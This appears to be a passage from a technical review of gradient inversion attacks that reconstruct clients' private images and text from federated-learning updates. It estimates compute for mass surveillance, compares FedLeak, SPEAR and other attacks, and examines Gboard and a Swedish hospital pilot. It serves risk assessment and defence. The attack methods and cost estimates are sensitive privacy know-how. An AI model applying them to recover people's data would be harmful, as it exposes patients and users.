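An attack may involve four kinds of work: the reconstruction itself, preparation such as training a generator, tuning and restarts, and deciding which outputs are true. Published run times usually cover only the reconstruction. In *FEDLAD*, Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield (2024) compared the original papers for four well-known attacks, including Zhu's and Geiping's, and found that none reported the attack's computing requirements.

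### The time for one batch

In an early estimate from 2021, Huang and colleagues ran Geiping's attack on a ResNet-18 with 32 × 32 pictures for 10,000 iterations, using one RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. Each batch took about 0.25 GPU hours, or 15 minutes on the one card, and batch size made little difference to the time.

Zhao, Dabholkar and colleagues (2024), in *Leak and Learn*, timed the same attack on an A100, a data-centre processor. Fan and colleagues timed five attacks on an RTX 4090, a newer consumer card. They don't give the batch size or resolution for their timings, but the accompanying convergence curve is for a ten-layer ResNet and batches of 64 ImageNet pictures.

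| Attack | Private data and network | Hardware | Minutes for 10,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping's (Huang and colleagues) | 32 × 32 pictures, ResNet-18 | RTX 2080 Ti | 15 |
| Geiping's (*Leak and Learn*) | 32 × 32 pictures, batches of 4–16, ResNet-18 | A100 | 7 |
| Geiping's (*Leak and Learn*) | Handwritten digits, batches of 8–32, small network | A100 | 1 |
| Geiping's and *See through Gradients* (Fan and colleagues) | See above | RTX 4090 | 5 |
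| GGL and ROG, which use generators (Fan and colleagues) | See above | RTX 4090 | 11 |
| FedLeak (Fan and colleagues) | See above | RTX 4090 | 20 |

The first two rows are for the same attack and network, so the newer processor roughly halved the time. But an A100 costs much more than a consumer card, so this doesn't show that the attack became cheaper.

FedLeak, Fan and colleagues' own attack, uses no auxiliary data but takes almost twice as long as the two attacks that use generators. All of these running times are longer than an attacker needs. FedLeak recovered most of the recognizable content within about 1,000 iterations, or two minutes, and barely improved after 4,000. Geiping's attack settled after about 1,000 iterations and the generator attacks after about 2,000.

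Some attacks solve equations layer by layer instead of searching. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) describes one called R-CONV. It is substantially faster than an earlier attack of this kind because it doesn't have to reconstruct every layer's output.

### From one batch to a thousand clients

Huang's figure allows a rough estimate of the compute needed for mass surveillance. A client with 50,000 pictures and batches of 128 takes 391 steps to go through its data once. At 0.25 GPU hours per step, inverting all 391 steps takes about 98 GPU hours. Doing this to 1,000 such clients takes about 98,000 GPU hours, which is about 11 years on one card or four days on 1,000 cards.

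This assumes the attacker sees the gradient from every step, as in FedSGD. A FedAvg client would send one update for the whole pass. An attacker who simulated the client's training would have to compute 391 gradients for each guess, so 10,000 guesses would take roughly as much computation as 391 separate attacks. The attacker would also have to recover all 50,000 pictures in a single search.

The estimate does not measure the quality of the reconstructed pictures. Zhao, Dabholkar and colleagues attacked all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures at three batch sizes. The model was untrained, and the attacker knew the labels. They then trained a new classifier on the reconstructions and tested it on real pictures.

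| Batch size | Days on one A100 | PSNR of the reconstructions | Accuracy of the new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.2 | 27.9 | 90.3% |
| 8 | 31.7 | 20.8 | 86.2% |
| 16 | 15.8 | 15.9 | 76.8% |

Small batches give the attacker much better pictures but take longer to process. For comparison, a classifier trained on the real pictures reached 94.4%, and federated learning with ten clients reached 72.8%. So even the rough reconstructions were useful as training data.

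An attacker can also monitor many clients without recovering everything. Inverting one batch from each of 1,000 clients takes 250 GPU hours, based on Huang's figure.

Attacking one client takes even less compute. Huang and colleagues estimate that recovering one picture takes 0.25 GPU hours whether the client has 5,000 pictures or 500,000, because the attacker needs the gradient from only one training step. But the attacker gets whichever pictures were in that step's batch. To find a particular picture among 50,000, the attacker would have to invert about half of the batches on average, which would take 49 GPU hours, assuming they could recognize the picture when it appeared.

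The InstaHide defence removes this advantage by blending each private picture with several others and flipping the signs of random pixels before training. The attack that Huang and colleagues considered has to recover the encoded pictures from many epochs, then work out which ones share a private picture. The time for the second step grows at least with the square of the number of encoded pictures.

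| Pictures held by the client | GPU hours to recover one, no defence | GPU hours to recover one, InstaHide |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 934 |
| 50,000 | 0.25 | 46,579 |
| 500,000 | 0.25 | 4,215,524 |

In tests, the version of InstaHide that blends four pictures added 6% to training time and lowered the model's accuracy from 93.4% to 90.0%. Its protection depends on how much computation the best known attack requires, and a faster way to match the encoded pictures would reduce that amount.

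### Preparing generators, inversion networks and denoisers

An attacker needs to train a generator only if a suitable one isn't already available. Li and colleagues' portrait generator took about 250,000 training steps, but for ImageNet they used BigGAN, which was free to download.

Each reconstruction can still be slow when the attacker has a generator. GGL has to run a new search for every picture, and Li and colleagues ran 800 rounds of 50 candidates each, or 40,000 generated pictures per reconstruction. In Fan and colleagues' timings, GGL took about twice as long as Geiping's attack for the same number of iterations.

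An inversion network like Wu and colleagues' LTI replaces the search. Guo and colleagues trained theirs for 5,000 epochs, after which each client's gradient needs only one pass through the network. If the preparation takes 500 GPU hours and each search would have taken 0.25, the network starts to save GPU time after 2,000 batches. For the 391,000 batches in the mass surveillance example, 500 hours is about half a percent of the GPU time that searching would take. An attacker with one target would use 2,000 times as much GPU time as a single search takes.

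The savings may last only one round, because the network learns how gradients relate to pictures for one set of model weights, and those weights change after every round. The attacker can use the same network on every client in a round, since they all receive the same model, but may have to retrain it for the next round. A generator doesn't need this retraining, because what it learns about pictures doesn't depend on the shared model.

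*GUIDE* falls between the two approaches because it keeps the search but can shorten it. The attacker first has to run the original attack many times to produce the 106,000 training pairs. In the ImageNet experiment, the attack ran for 25,000 iterations, and GUIDE saved the attack's output every 2,000. If each picture supplied 12 pairs, the attacker had to reconstruct about 8,800 pictures. Training the diffusion model then took 700,000 steps on an A100.

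Afterwards, the attacker can stop the search early and use the denoiser to finish the reconstruction. On batches of 256 full-size pictures, 2,000 iterations with the denoiser scored 0.63 on DreamSim (lower is better), close to the 0.60 that the original attack reached after 25,000. With 4,000 iterations, the score was 0.55. Judged by DreamSim, the denoiser would cut the search by 84% to 92%. But on LPIPS, where lower is also better, 2,000 iterations with the denoiser scored 0.66, compared with 0.48 for the full attack without it.

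When a client changes its defence, the attacker has to do more preparation. When clients compressed their gradients, GUIDE needed about 81,000 new pairs for one compression method and 76,000 for another, and had to fine-tune a separate denoiser for each.

### Tuning and restarts

Researchers testing an attack have the private pictures, and many use them to choose its settings. Li and colleagues picked GGL's loss function by comparing reconstructions of ten portraits with the originals. Huang and colleagues tried seven weights for total variation and kept the best one for each defence.

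A real attacker has to tune the attack on its own images instead, which adds to the preparation time. Trying seven weights with four random starting points each takes 28 runs, or 7 GPU hours at Huang's rate, for a single practice batch. The real attack then takes one GPU hour if it also uses four starting points.

The rehearsal has to resemble the real attack because the best settings vary widely. Huang's best weight was 0.01 for one defence and 0.1 for another. Guo and colleagues used 0.01 for CIFAR images and 0.000001 for ImageNet. An attacker who knows the resolution and the defence could allow for these differences, but an unexpected defence could make the tuned settings useless.

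Total computing budgets give some idea of the work behind a published result. All the experiments in *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* (2024), which compares defences against several attacks, took an estimated 800 GPU hours, mostly on V100s, an older data-centre processor. That is 3,200 times Huang's figure for one batch, though tuning accounts for only part of the total. According to the paper, its search for good settings may be incomplete because of limited time.

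Restarts are fairer if the attacker chooses among the results without seeing the private picture. Li and colleagues ran each of the older attacks four times and kept the result with the lowest loss, which a real attacker could also do with four times the computation. *See through Gradients* runs several searches at once from different random starts and penalizes those that stray from their consensus, so its computation also increases with the number of searches.

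When a standard attack produced noisy pictures, Fan and colleagues found that neither restarting it nor temporarily using larger steps fixed the problem. Combining updates from several rounds can improve a reconstruction, but the computation grows with the number of updates, and Baglin and colleagues consider one such attack computationally unrealistic over long training.

### Telling true outputs from false ones

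Baglin and colleagues' benchmark doesn't let the attacker know how good a reconstruction is, but researchers still need the private images to calculate the scores. Gradient matching returns a batch in no particular order, so they have to pair each output with a private image before they can score it.

Pairing outputs with originals doesn't in itself give the attack an unfair advantage, but some ways of pairing them can. Baglin and colleagues match outputs and originals one to one. Fan and colleagues take the most similar output for each original, so one output can count for several originals. In a batch of 64, some of those matches could be good by chance.

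Judging outputs by eye takes time even with the originals at hand. Fan and colleagues asked three volunteers whether FedLeak's pictures of lung and colon tissue showed the same content as the private ones. Because this took so long, they did it for only one client at six points in training. The volunteers accepted 20.4% of the pictures. At that rate, a real attacker would get about four failures for every success and would have no originals to tell them apart.

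Exact attacks can have the same problem. Zhao, Dabholkar and colleagues tested LOKI, in which an active server adds layers to the model and recovers pictures by division. Some of the output was blends of several pictures, which the researchers had to remove by hand. LOKI also doesn't show which label belongs to which picture, so anyone who wants labelled data has to work that out too. The newer attacks from Diana and colleagues and from *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* avoid the sorting by certifying each recovered sample.

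How much sorting an attacker needs to do depends on how the data will be used. When Zhao, Dabholkar and colleagues removed all reconstructions with a PSNR below 14 from the batches of 16, the new classifier's accuracy fell slightly, from 76.8% to 75.5%. An attacker collecting training data can therefore keep everything, but one who wants to read a diagnosis from a particular patient's scan has to know whether that scan is real. A convincing image is poor evidence of this, because GGL can produce one from random noise.

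### Whether cost limits the threat

Fan and colleagues' objection to auxiliary information holds for an attacker who has to train a generator or denoiser for a single target. It is weak when a generator is freely available, and their own timings show that an attack without auxiliary data can take longer to run. For an attacker with thousands of targets, preparation is a small part of the total work.

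Computing time is a serious obstacle to recovering everything from every client, particularly if clients use small batches, but a minor one for a company or government agency that wants to examine a few people. By the estimates above, attacking a batch of small images takes less than a day on one consumer graphics card, even with tuning and restarts. Faster hardware will reduce that time further.

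Complexity is also a temporary obstacle, because many researchers publish their code. Huang, Li and Fan, each with colleagues, released theirs, and *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* took its version of Geiping's attack and the settings from Huang's release. An attack can be hard to repeat without published code. Zhao, Dabholkar and colleagues left *See through Gradients* out of their tests because the original code wasn't available and other people's versions didn't match the published results.

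A larger budget may not help an attacker who has no suitable data to train a generator, or whose target is the kind of modern network that resisted Valadi and colleagues' attacks.

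## Attacks said to work without auxiliary information

Two studies from 2025 differ on how much a server can recover without statistics from the client or data like the client's. Fan and colleagues say their attack, FedLeak, reconstructs private images in realistic federated learning. Valadi and colleagues find that most modern image networks resist attack even when the client trains on a single image. Both groups assume an honest-but-curious server and attack 224 × 224 pixel images.

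FedLeak uses some outside knowledge. The server has the clients' learning rate and batch size, infers the labels from the gradient, and uses a total variation penalty to discourage noisy images. The attack doesn't use the clients' BatchNorm statistics, an auxiliary dataset or an image generator.

### Blaming the search

FedLeak is based on Fan and colleagues' view that earlier attacks failed because they optimized poorly. In their single-picture test, a standard attack returned noise whose gradient was a distance of 0.15 to 0.2 from the client's. For comparison, they added noise to the true picture. Changing every pixel by 16 brightness levels out of 255 moved its gradient by less than 0.1. The attack had therefore stopped farther from the client's gradient than the noisy copy was.

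The network in this test was fully connected, so a server could normally have recovered the picture exactly by dividing the first layer's gradients. Gradient matching failed to recover it even though the gradient contained the necessary information. This supports Fan and colleagues' diagnosis in an easy case, but it doesn't show that the gradient of a large convolutional network is equally informative.

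Their explanation concerns the size of the steps. Let x be the private data, x_j the guess after j steps, D the distance between the gradients and s the step size. Suppose two conditions hold:

- ⟨x_j − x, ∇D⟩ > µ · ‖x_j − x‖², so that moving downhill brings the guess towards the private data.
- ‖∇D‖² < L · ‖x_j − x‖², so that the slope is not too steep.

The error after the next step then satisfies

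‖x_(j+1) − x‖² < (1 − 2sµ + s²L) · ‖x_j − x‖²

The guess gets closer to the private data whenever the step size s is below 2µ/L. In Fan and colleagues' measurements, this limit was very small and kept changing, so no fixed step size worked well. FedLeak tries to raise µ and lower L.

To raise µ, the attack ranks the entries of the dummy gradient by size at each step and matches only the largest half with the client's. Fan and colleagues argue that large entries react more strongly to changes in the picture, and found a correlation of 0.74 between size and sensitivity in a network's last layer. They then varied the share of entries that the attack matches, using batches of 32 CIFAR-10 pictures.

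| Share of the gradient matched | PSNR |
|---|---|
| 15% | 18.85 |
| 30% | 20.34 |
| 50% | 21.33 |
| 80% | 19.80 |
| 100% | 15.06 |

Ignoring half the gradient improved the reconstruction by 6.3 decibels. Discarding part of the gradient can't add information, so the gain must come from an easier search. Du and colleagues, who are sceptical of these attacks, had seen a similar effect on GoogLeNet, an older image network. When they matched only the gradient of one early block, which contains 2.27% of the parameters, LPIPS improved from 0.205 to 0.088.

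To lower L, FedLeak adds a penalty on the steepness of D. Computing this penalty exactly would require second derivatives, so the attack calculates the gradient of D at the current guess and at a second point nearby, then takes a weighted average of the two. Fan and colleagues illustrate the idea by minimizing y = x² from x = 0.5 with a step size of 1. The gradient there is 1, so an ordinary step moves the guess to −0.5, where the gradient is −1, and the search alternates between the two points forever. Weighting the first gradient at 70% and the second at 30% gives 0.4, which moves the guess to 0.1.

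Their algorithm, however, takes the second point uphill from the guess, which would lengthen the step in this example. The published scores don't show how much the technique helps. The five scores for different blending weights are identical to five of the scores for different matching shares, and the score for FedLeak's standard weight differs from the main results. One of the two lists was probably copied by mistake.

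FedLeak gains little from its general knowledge of images. Removing the total variation penalty lowers PSNR only from 21.33 to 21.05, and removing a penalty that favours sparse activity inside the network lowers it to 20.84. Inferring the labels helps more. On batches of 64 ImageNet pictures, FedLeak identified 96.9% of the labels, which raised PSNR from 17.50 to 19.01.

### FedLeak's protocol and scores

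Fan and colleagues tested FedLeak under conditions drawn from federated learning software and published applications, mostly in medicine. Their protocol covers eight factors.

| Factor | What they tested | Their reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 16 to 64 | Typical of software examples and published studies |
| Network | Convolutional networks and a vision transformer (ViT) | 35 of 47 medical studies used convolutional networks and 4 used transformers |
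| Data | Small benchmarks, ImageNet, skin lesions, lung and colon tissue | Real pictures have higher resolution than the usual benchmarks |
| Attack stage | Every 2,000 rounds, from the start to round 10,000 | A client may not take part in the first rounds |
| Starting weights | Random and pretrained | Both occur in medical studies |
| Auxiliary information | No client statistics or similar data | A server may not have them |
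| Local steps | 1 to 12 | One step and one epoch are the most common choices |
| Defences | Added noise, quantization and three specialized methods | Most of 89 medical studies used no defence, and six added noise |

The experiments on FedLeak begin with a configuration that is easy to attack, change one factor at a time and usually keep the value that makes the attack harder. The choice of network is an exception. The vision transformer resisted FedLeak better than ResNet-10, a small convolutional network, but the experiments kept ResNet-10 because convolutional networks are more common.

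The next table gives PSNR for a pretrained ResNet-10 when clients take one local step, alongside two attacks that use generators, GGL and ROG.

| Private pictures | Batch size | GGL | ROG | FedLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 16 | 12.50 | 16.26 | 20.07 |
| ImageNet | 64 | 10.17 | 12.96 | 19.01 |
| Skin lesions | 16 | 11.76 | 14.54 | 23.35 |
| Skin lesions | 64 | 9.81 | 11.47 | 22.16 |
| Lung and colon tissue | 16 | 10.81 | 11.33 | 18.40 |
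| Lung and colon tissue | 64 | 9.48 | 10.27 | 16.06 |

FedLeak also beat *See through Gradients*, which uses BatchNorm statistics, scoring 23.06 decibels to its 11.26 on batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images. Fan and colleagues ran the older attacks with default settings and don't say whether *See through Gradients* received the private batch's exact statistics or stored averages. Their results show that a better search can beat particular attacks that have more information, but not that the information is useless, because nobody tested how much FedLeak would improve with the same statistics or generator.

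These high scores all come from clients that took a single local step. With batches of 16 tissue pictures, FedLeak's PSNR fell from 18.40 after one step to 15.57 after four and 13.55 after twelve. Twelve steps is about one pass over each client's 200 pictures. On Fan and colleagues' scale, a PSNR between 10 and 15 means only a small portion of the data is recognizable. The 20.4% of pictures that their volunteers accepted came from the twelve-step test, where the volunteers accepted 0.35% of ROG's pictures.

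Taking extra steps protected clients but lowered accuracy from about 90% to 85%. Deliberate defences lowered it more. When clients took one step, only quantization, which stores each gradient entry with fewer bits, brought PSNR below 10, and the model's accuracy dropped to 10%. In Du and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, quantization to two bits per entry stopped the attacks and lowered accuracy by at most five percentage points. They used different attacks and pictures, and a different threshold for success, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

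### Modern image networks

Valadi and colleagues attacked five networks in their standard ImageNet configurations. ViT-B/16, Swin-T and SwinV2-T are transformers, ConvNeXt-T is convolutional, and MaxViT-T combines the two designs. Conditions were easy for the attacker. Each update came from one picture, the label was known, and there was no dropout (a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network). They made 30 attack runs on each network, with tuned settings.

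| Network | SSIM | What the reconstruction showed |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.387 | Coarse structure and colours |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.343 | Faint traces of the overall colour |
| SwinV2-T | 0.338 | Faint traces of the overall colour |
| MaxViT-T | 0.214 | Almost entirely noise |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.017 | Almost entirely noise |

Swin-T leaked only when the client sent the gradient of a single picture. With two pictures in the batch, the reconstructions were almost entirely noise.

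The comparison uses one picture, which Valadi and colleagues chose from five because it leaked best from Swin-T. This makes it a demanding test for Swin-T, but a different picture might have leaked more from the other four networks. The tuning and repeated runs rule out bad luck for this picture and this kind of attack.

Valadi and colleagues suspect that the networks' first layers explain much of the difference. ViT-B/16 divides the picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a single vector, which mixes the pixels before they reach later layers. Smaller patches keep more information about where things are. They attribute an earlier successful attack on ViT-B/16 to nonstandard settings. They caution that they observed patterns across networks but didn't establish causes.

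Valadi and colleagues then attacked several versions of YOLOv8-nano, a small network that finds and labels objects in photographs. The attack failed on the original network with one picture per update, even with normalization frozen (inference mode) and a simpler data pipeline and loss. They next replaced the network's internal modules with simpler blocks like those in a ResNet. The attack still failed on a pre-activation version of this kind in training mode, and it recovered meaningful content only from a simplified version in inference mode.

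Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a broader comparison. They consider plain gradient matching the most practical type of attack because it needs no generator, auxiliary dataset or malicious server, but they find its performance unsatisfactory. When clients trained on CIFAR-100 for one to five epochs, PSNR never exceeded 15.2 decibels, even if the server could simulate their training. They tested Geiping's 2020 attack, so their conclusion is fair for ordinary gradient matching but not for FedLeak.

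Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on the reconstruction error, which grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of values per picture. Their proof assumes that the search has a single, bowl-shaped minimum. Gradient matching on a real network rarely satisfies this assumption, so the formula is a reason to expect larger batches to be harder to reconstruct, but not a reliable prediction of how much harder.

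### Whether the gradient determines the data

Valadi and colleagues interpret attacks' consistent failure as strong evidence that the gradient lacks the necessary information, whereas Fan and colleagues think the gradient usually contains it. Both groups give a mathematical argument based on whether two different batches can produce the same gradient.

Under Du and colleagues' theorem, they can when the batch contains more values than the model has parameters. The ImageNet version of ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million parameters, and a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the threshold is about 78 pictures. A client that trains on a few hundred pictures before sending an update exceeds this, whereas with 32 × 32 pictures the threshold was in the thousands.

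Crossing the threshold doesn't necessarily protect the client. Du and colleagues' proof relies on a small change to the private data that leaves the gradient the same, so the alternative batch may look almost identical to the real one. If a server recovered a patient's scan with a change too small to see, it would still have what the scan shows.

Fan and colleagues argue that a second input is unlikely to produce the same gradient, because the server has far more equations than unknowns. Each entry of the gradient gives an equation, and each pixel value is an unknown. For one handwritten digit, their ResNet-10 supplies 4.9 million equations for 784 unknowns. They also cite a theorem from Geiping and colleagues that, in networks that begin with fully connected layers, two different inputs can't have the same gradient if the error signals reaching those layers aren't zero.

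This argument is weaker for batches. Fan and colleagues note that two batches can have the same summed gradient even when their individual gradients differ. For f(x) = x², the gradient is 2x, so the inputs 3 and −1 give 6 − 2 = 4, and the inputs 0 and 2 give 0 + 4 = 4. They set this possibility aside and analyse only single inputs, although their attack targets batches.

Their experiments also go beyond the range where equations outnumber unknowns. ResNet-10 has 4.9 million parameters, about as many as there are values in 33 pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. A batch of 64 has 9.6 million values, nearly twice the number of parameters, yet FedLeak scored 22.16 decibels on skin lesions. Real pictures are much more regular than arbitrary lists of pixel values, so fewer equations may be enough to recover a rough likeness. ViT-B/16 has roughly 86 million parameters, more than 500 for every value in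 a single picture, but Valadi and colleagues recovered only noise from it, so neither result follows from the parameter count.

A unique solution can also be hard to find. For example, the product of two large primes has only one factorization, but finding it is far harder than multiplying the primes. Gradient matching starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts its guess to bring the guess's gradient closer to the observed one. It may reach a guess that no small change can improve, even though the private picture would match perfectly.

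Limited precision causes a separate problem. Suppose the private values are x = 2 and y = 3, and the server has two equations:

x + y = 5

x + 1.001y = 5.003

Only the pair (2, 3) satisfies both. But (5, 0) satisfies the first exactly and misses the second by 0.003, so a client that rounded its numbers to two decimal places would make the two pairs indistinguishable. The same problem can occur in a network if very different pictures have nearly equal gradients. A better search would help a server that gets stuck, but it can't restore differences that rounding or added noise has removed.

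### Exact recovery of text and small networks

Some attacks avoid this uncertainty by exploiting the algebra of a fully connected layer. Put a batch's b inputs in the columns of a matrix X, and the error signals in a matrix E with one row per neuron and one column per sample. The layer's weight gradient is then

G = E · Xᵀ

Each row of G mixes the same b inputs in different proportions. If the layer has many more neurons and input dimensions than the batch has samples, much of G is redundant.

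This repetition is especially revealing for text, because a server can list every token in the vocabulary. Suppose token embeddings have three entries and the private text has two tokens, (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). Any mixture of the two has a third entry equal to twice the first plus the second. A token with the embedding (1, 1, 1) doesn't fit this pattern, so the server can rule it out without guessing the rest of the text. The test works only if the private tokens' embeddings don't span every direction, which limits how much text one gradient can expose.

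DAGER, a 2024 attack on large language models by Petrov and colleagues, builds on this idea. According to *SPEAR++* (2025), it lets an honest-but-curious server use the structure of the gradient to filter out incorrect text sequences and recover the correct ones exactly. The approach doesn't work on pictures, because nobody can list all of them.

*SPEAR* (2024) extended exact recovery to pictures and other continuous data. It uses a standard calculation to split G into two factors, L and R. The true error signals are L · Q and the true inputs are Q⁻¹ · R for some b × b matrix Q, which the server has to find. Every invertible Q reproduces G, so the layer's algebra allows infinitely many answers even when the server receives more numbers than the inputs contain. For example, a layer with 200 neurons gives the server 614,400 numbers for 20 CIFAR-10 pictures, which contain 61,440 values in total.

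ReLU activations make it possible to identify the right one. Each sample leaves about half the neurons inactive, so about half of E consists of zeros, and a wrong Q almost never produces so many. *SPEAR* looks for one column of Q at a time:

1. Pick b − 1 neurons at random.
2. Find the column that would make the error signals of all those neurons zero.
3. Check whether the same column also makes many other error signals zero. If so, it probably belongs to a real sample.
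4. Repeat until there are enough columns to reconstruct the batch.

The guess succeeds if one of the samples activated none of the chosen neurons. Unlike simple division, this doesn't require a neuron that only one sample activates. In a layer of 200 neurons, about 100 are inactive for any given sample, so suitable sets exist, but the server doesn't know which they are. For a given sample in a batch of size b, the chance of picking a suitable set is roughly 1 in 2^(b−1), which is about 1 in 500,000 for a batch of 20 and 1 in 6 × 10²⁹ for a batch of 100. *SPEAR* recovered ImageNet pictures exactly from batches of up to about 25 on fully connected networks. In theory it can handle much larger batches, but the time required grows exponentially with batch size.

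*SPEAR++* keeps the same algebra but replaces the random guesses with a guided search. The search starts from a random column and adjusts it to reduce the sum of the absolute error signals, which favours columns with many zeros. The table shows how often this recovered a whole CIFAR-10 batch almost perfectly (average PSNR above 90 decibels). The network had three hidden layers, and the search used up to a million starting points per batch.

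| Neurons per hidden layer | Batch size | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% |

A different optimizer raised the last figure to 77%, so the search again caused part of that failure. Still, the attack stops working long before the values in the data outnumber the parameters. A first layer with 1,000 neurons has as many weights as there are values in 1,000 pictures, but recovery failed completely at 150.

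Local training gave clients little protection against *SPEAR++*. In one test, clients with 150 pictures trained for 15 epochs in mini-batches of 30 (75 steps), and the attack still recovered 92% of these batches with an average PSNR above 25 decibels. In another test, it recovered 75% of batches of 20 to the same standard after clients added noise about as large as a typical gradient entry.

These attacks need no labels, image priors or auxiliary data, and the server can infer the batch size from the structure of G. But they work only on a fully connected layer that uses ReLU, with a batch no larger than the layer's number of inputs or outputs. They recover the original picture only if that layer is the network's first. ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt normally use GELU, a smooth activation function that doesn't produce the exact zeros *SPEAR* needs, so *SPEAR*'s success is consistent with Valadi and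 colleagues' failures. The risk is greater for models that begin with a wide fully connected ReLU layer, a common design for tabular data.

### Explaining the conflict over pictures

Valadi and colleagues matched the whole gradient by cosine distance, as Geiping did. They never tried matching only the largest entries, which improved FedLeak by 6.3 decibels. Their description of some failures as "empirical proofs of infeasibility" is therefore too strong, since they showed only that a well-tuned version of the usual attack fails.

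The networks also differ. Most of FedLeak's best results come from ResNet-10, and Valadi and colleagues themselves found that ResNets can leak, depending on the position and mode of their BatchNorm layers. Fan and colleagues don't say whether their clients computed gradients in training or inference mode, though their published code might show which. Inference mode would make their ResNet results much less surprising.

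Some of the disagreement may come from which images were used and how the reconstructions were scored. FedLeak did better on simple images, reaching 19.64 decibels on the smoothest fifth of the tissue images and 16.07 on the most detailed fifth. Fan and colleagues rely mainly on PSNR, which can be high for a blurry image with the right colours, whereas Valadi and colleagues looked for recognizable structure.

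None of this fully explains the results for vision transformers. FedLeak scored 15.64 decibels on a ViT with batches of 32 tissue images, while Valadi and colleagues got almost pure noise from a ViT with a single photograph. BatchNorm can't explain the difference, because a standard ViT uses LayerNorm. Fan and colleagues don't name the version of ViT or its patch size, so the two networks may have differed in a way that affected the results.

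The effect of batch size is just as puzzling. The attack on Swin-T failed when the batch grew from one picture to two, but FedLeak's reconstruction quality on ImageNet fell by only about one decibel when the batch grew from 16 to 64.

Researchers also disagree about whether larger networks are easier to attack. Fan and colleagues found that deeper ResNets were, with PSNR rising from 17.73 for 10 layers to 18.92 for 34. Guo and colleagues' attack did worse on one picture with ResNet-50 than on 64 pictures with ResNet-18, which they attribute to the search getting stuck more often. Partial matching might explain part of the difference, by letting FedLeak benefit from the extra parameters without getting stuck. It can't be the whole explanation, because ROG, which lacks partial matching, also improved slightly with depth in Fan and colleagues' tests.

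The two groups get opposite results for repeated labels. In Guo and colleagues' example with four CIFAR-10 images, PSNR fell from 22.0 with four different labels to 14.0 when all the labels were the same. FedLeak did slightly better on clients with one class (18.82) than on clients with five (17.73). Guo and colleagues gave their attacker the labels, whereas FedLeak has to infer them. Inferring them is much easier when there is one class, which may outweigh the difficulty of separating similar gradients.

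Running FedLeak on Valadi and colleagues' five networks in training mode, first with one picture and then with two, would show whether partial matching works where the earlier attacks failed. If it recovered recognizable pictures, the earlier failures would be due to the search. If it failed too, that would strengthen the case that these architectures protect clients, but it wouldn't rule out a better attack.

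## What deployments reveal and how to judge the risk

The attacks in the previous section all start from one client's update. Whether a real server has access to such an update depends on the system's design, and Google's phone keyboard and a Swedish hospital project differ completely in this respect.

### Google's phone keyboard

Google uses federated learning to train the language models that suggest and correct words in Gboard, its phone keyboard. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Google white paper, 2023) describes how the company combined this training with secure aggregation and differential privacy over several years.

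Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of many clients' updates. Suppose three phones have the values 3, 5 and 4 for one entry of their updates. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its value and the other subtracts.

| Phone | True value | Random numbers | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +20, +7 | 30 |
| B | 5 | −20, +50 | 35 |
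| C | 4 | −50, −7 | −53 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The random numbers cancel, so the server gets the correct sum. Real protocols draw these numbers from a much larger range, so that each value looks random by itself. The protocols can also still produce the sum if some phones drop out.

An honest-but-curious server therefore sees no individual updates in this system. If 1,000 phones each compute a gradient on 50 messages, the server gets one combined gradient for 50,000 messages, a far larger batch than passive attacks have recovered. The leak that McMahan and colleagues noted in word models would still show that someone in the group typed a rare word, but not who. The server also knows the training settings, because Google writes the software.

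An active server could get around secure aggregation, for example by filling a round with fake phones and one real phone, then subtracting the fake phones' updates from the sum to get the real phone's update. Users have to trust Google not to do this. The white paper discusses trusted execution environments as a future option. These are protected areas of a processor that can prove which program they are running.

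Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. Each phone shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed size, and the server adds random noise to the sum. Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) announced a next-word model for Spanish, which Google Research believed was the first production neural network trained directly on user data with a differential privacy guarantee. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) reported much stronger guarantees, with a privacy parameter ε (explained later in this section) below 1.

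The server adds the noise after summing, so differential privacy protects users from people who study the trained models. It doesn't limit what the server could learn from the sum before adding the noise. Users rely on secure aggregation for protection from the server.

### Two Swedish healthcare providers

In autumn 2022, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital asked the Swedish privacy authority, IMY, about a plan to train a model together to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported the project. The providers built the system but used no real patient data during the pilot.

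According to IMY's final report, *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), the two providers agree on the model's design, the training settings and the patient variables, such as sex, age and length of stay. They start from random weights, train locally for an agreed number of passes, and send their weights to a central server, which combines the two sets and returns the result.

The description does not mention secure aggregation, so the server would receive each provider's weights separately. The server's operator would also know the format of the patient records if they had access to the providers' agreement.

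Secure aggregation would not have hidden the providers' updates from each other. Each provider knows its own weights and receives the combined ones. If the server takes a plain average, and a weight is 0.30 at one provider and 0.40 in the combined model, the other provider's weight must be 2 × 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.50. Each provider also has an excellent auxiliary dataset, because it holds records of its own heart failure patients with the same variables.

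| | Google's keyboard | The Swedish project |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Many phones | Two healthcare providers |
| Does the server see individual updates? | No, if it follows the protocol | Yes |
| Can another client work out an update? | No, because each sum covers many phones | Yes, by subtraction |
| Formal privacy guarantee | Differential privacy for each user | None |

Banks would face the same problem in a small group. AI Sweden (2025) reports that banks want to detect money laundering across institutions without exposing their customers' data to one another. If only a few banks took part, each could learn a lot about the others by subtracting its own contribution from the total, even if the server saw only sums.

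### What IMY decided

IMY asked whether training would disclose one provider's patient data to the other. It considered two attacks on the shared model, neither of which was a gradient leakage attack.

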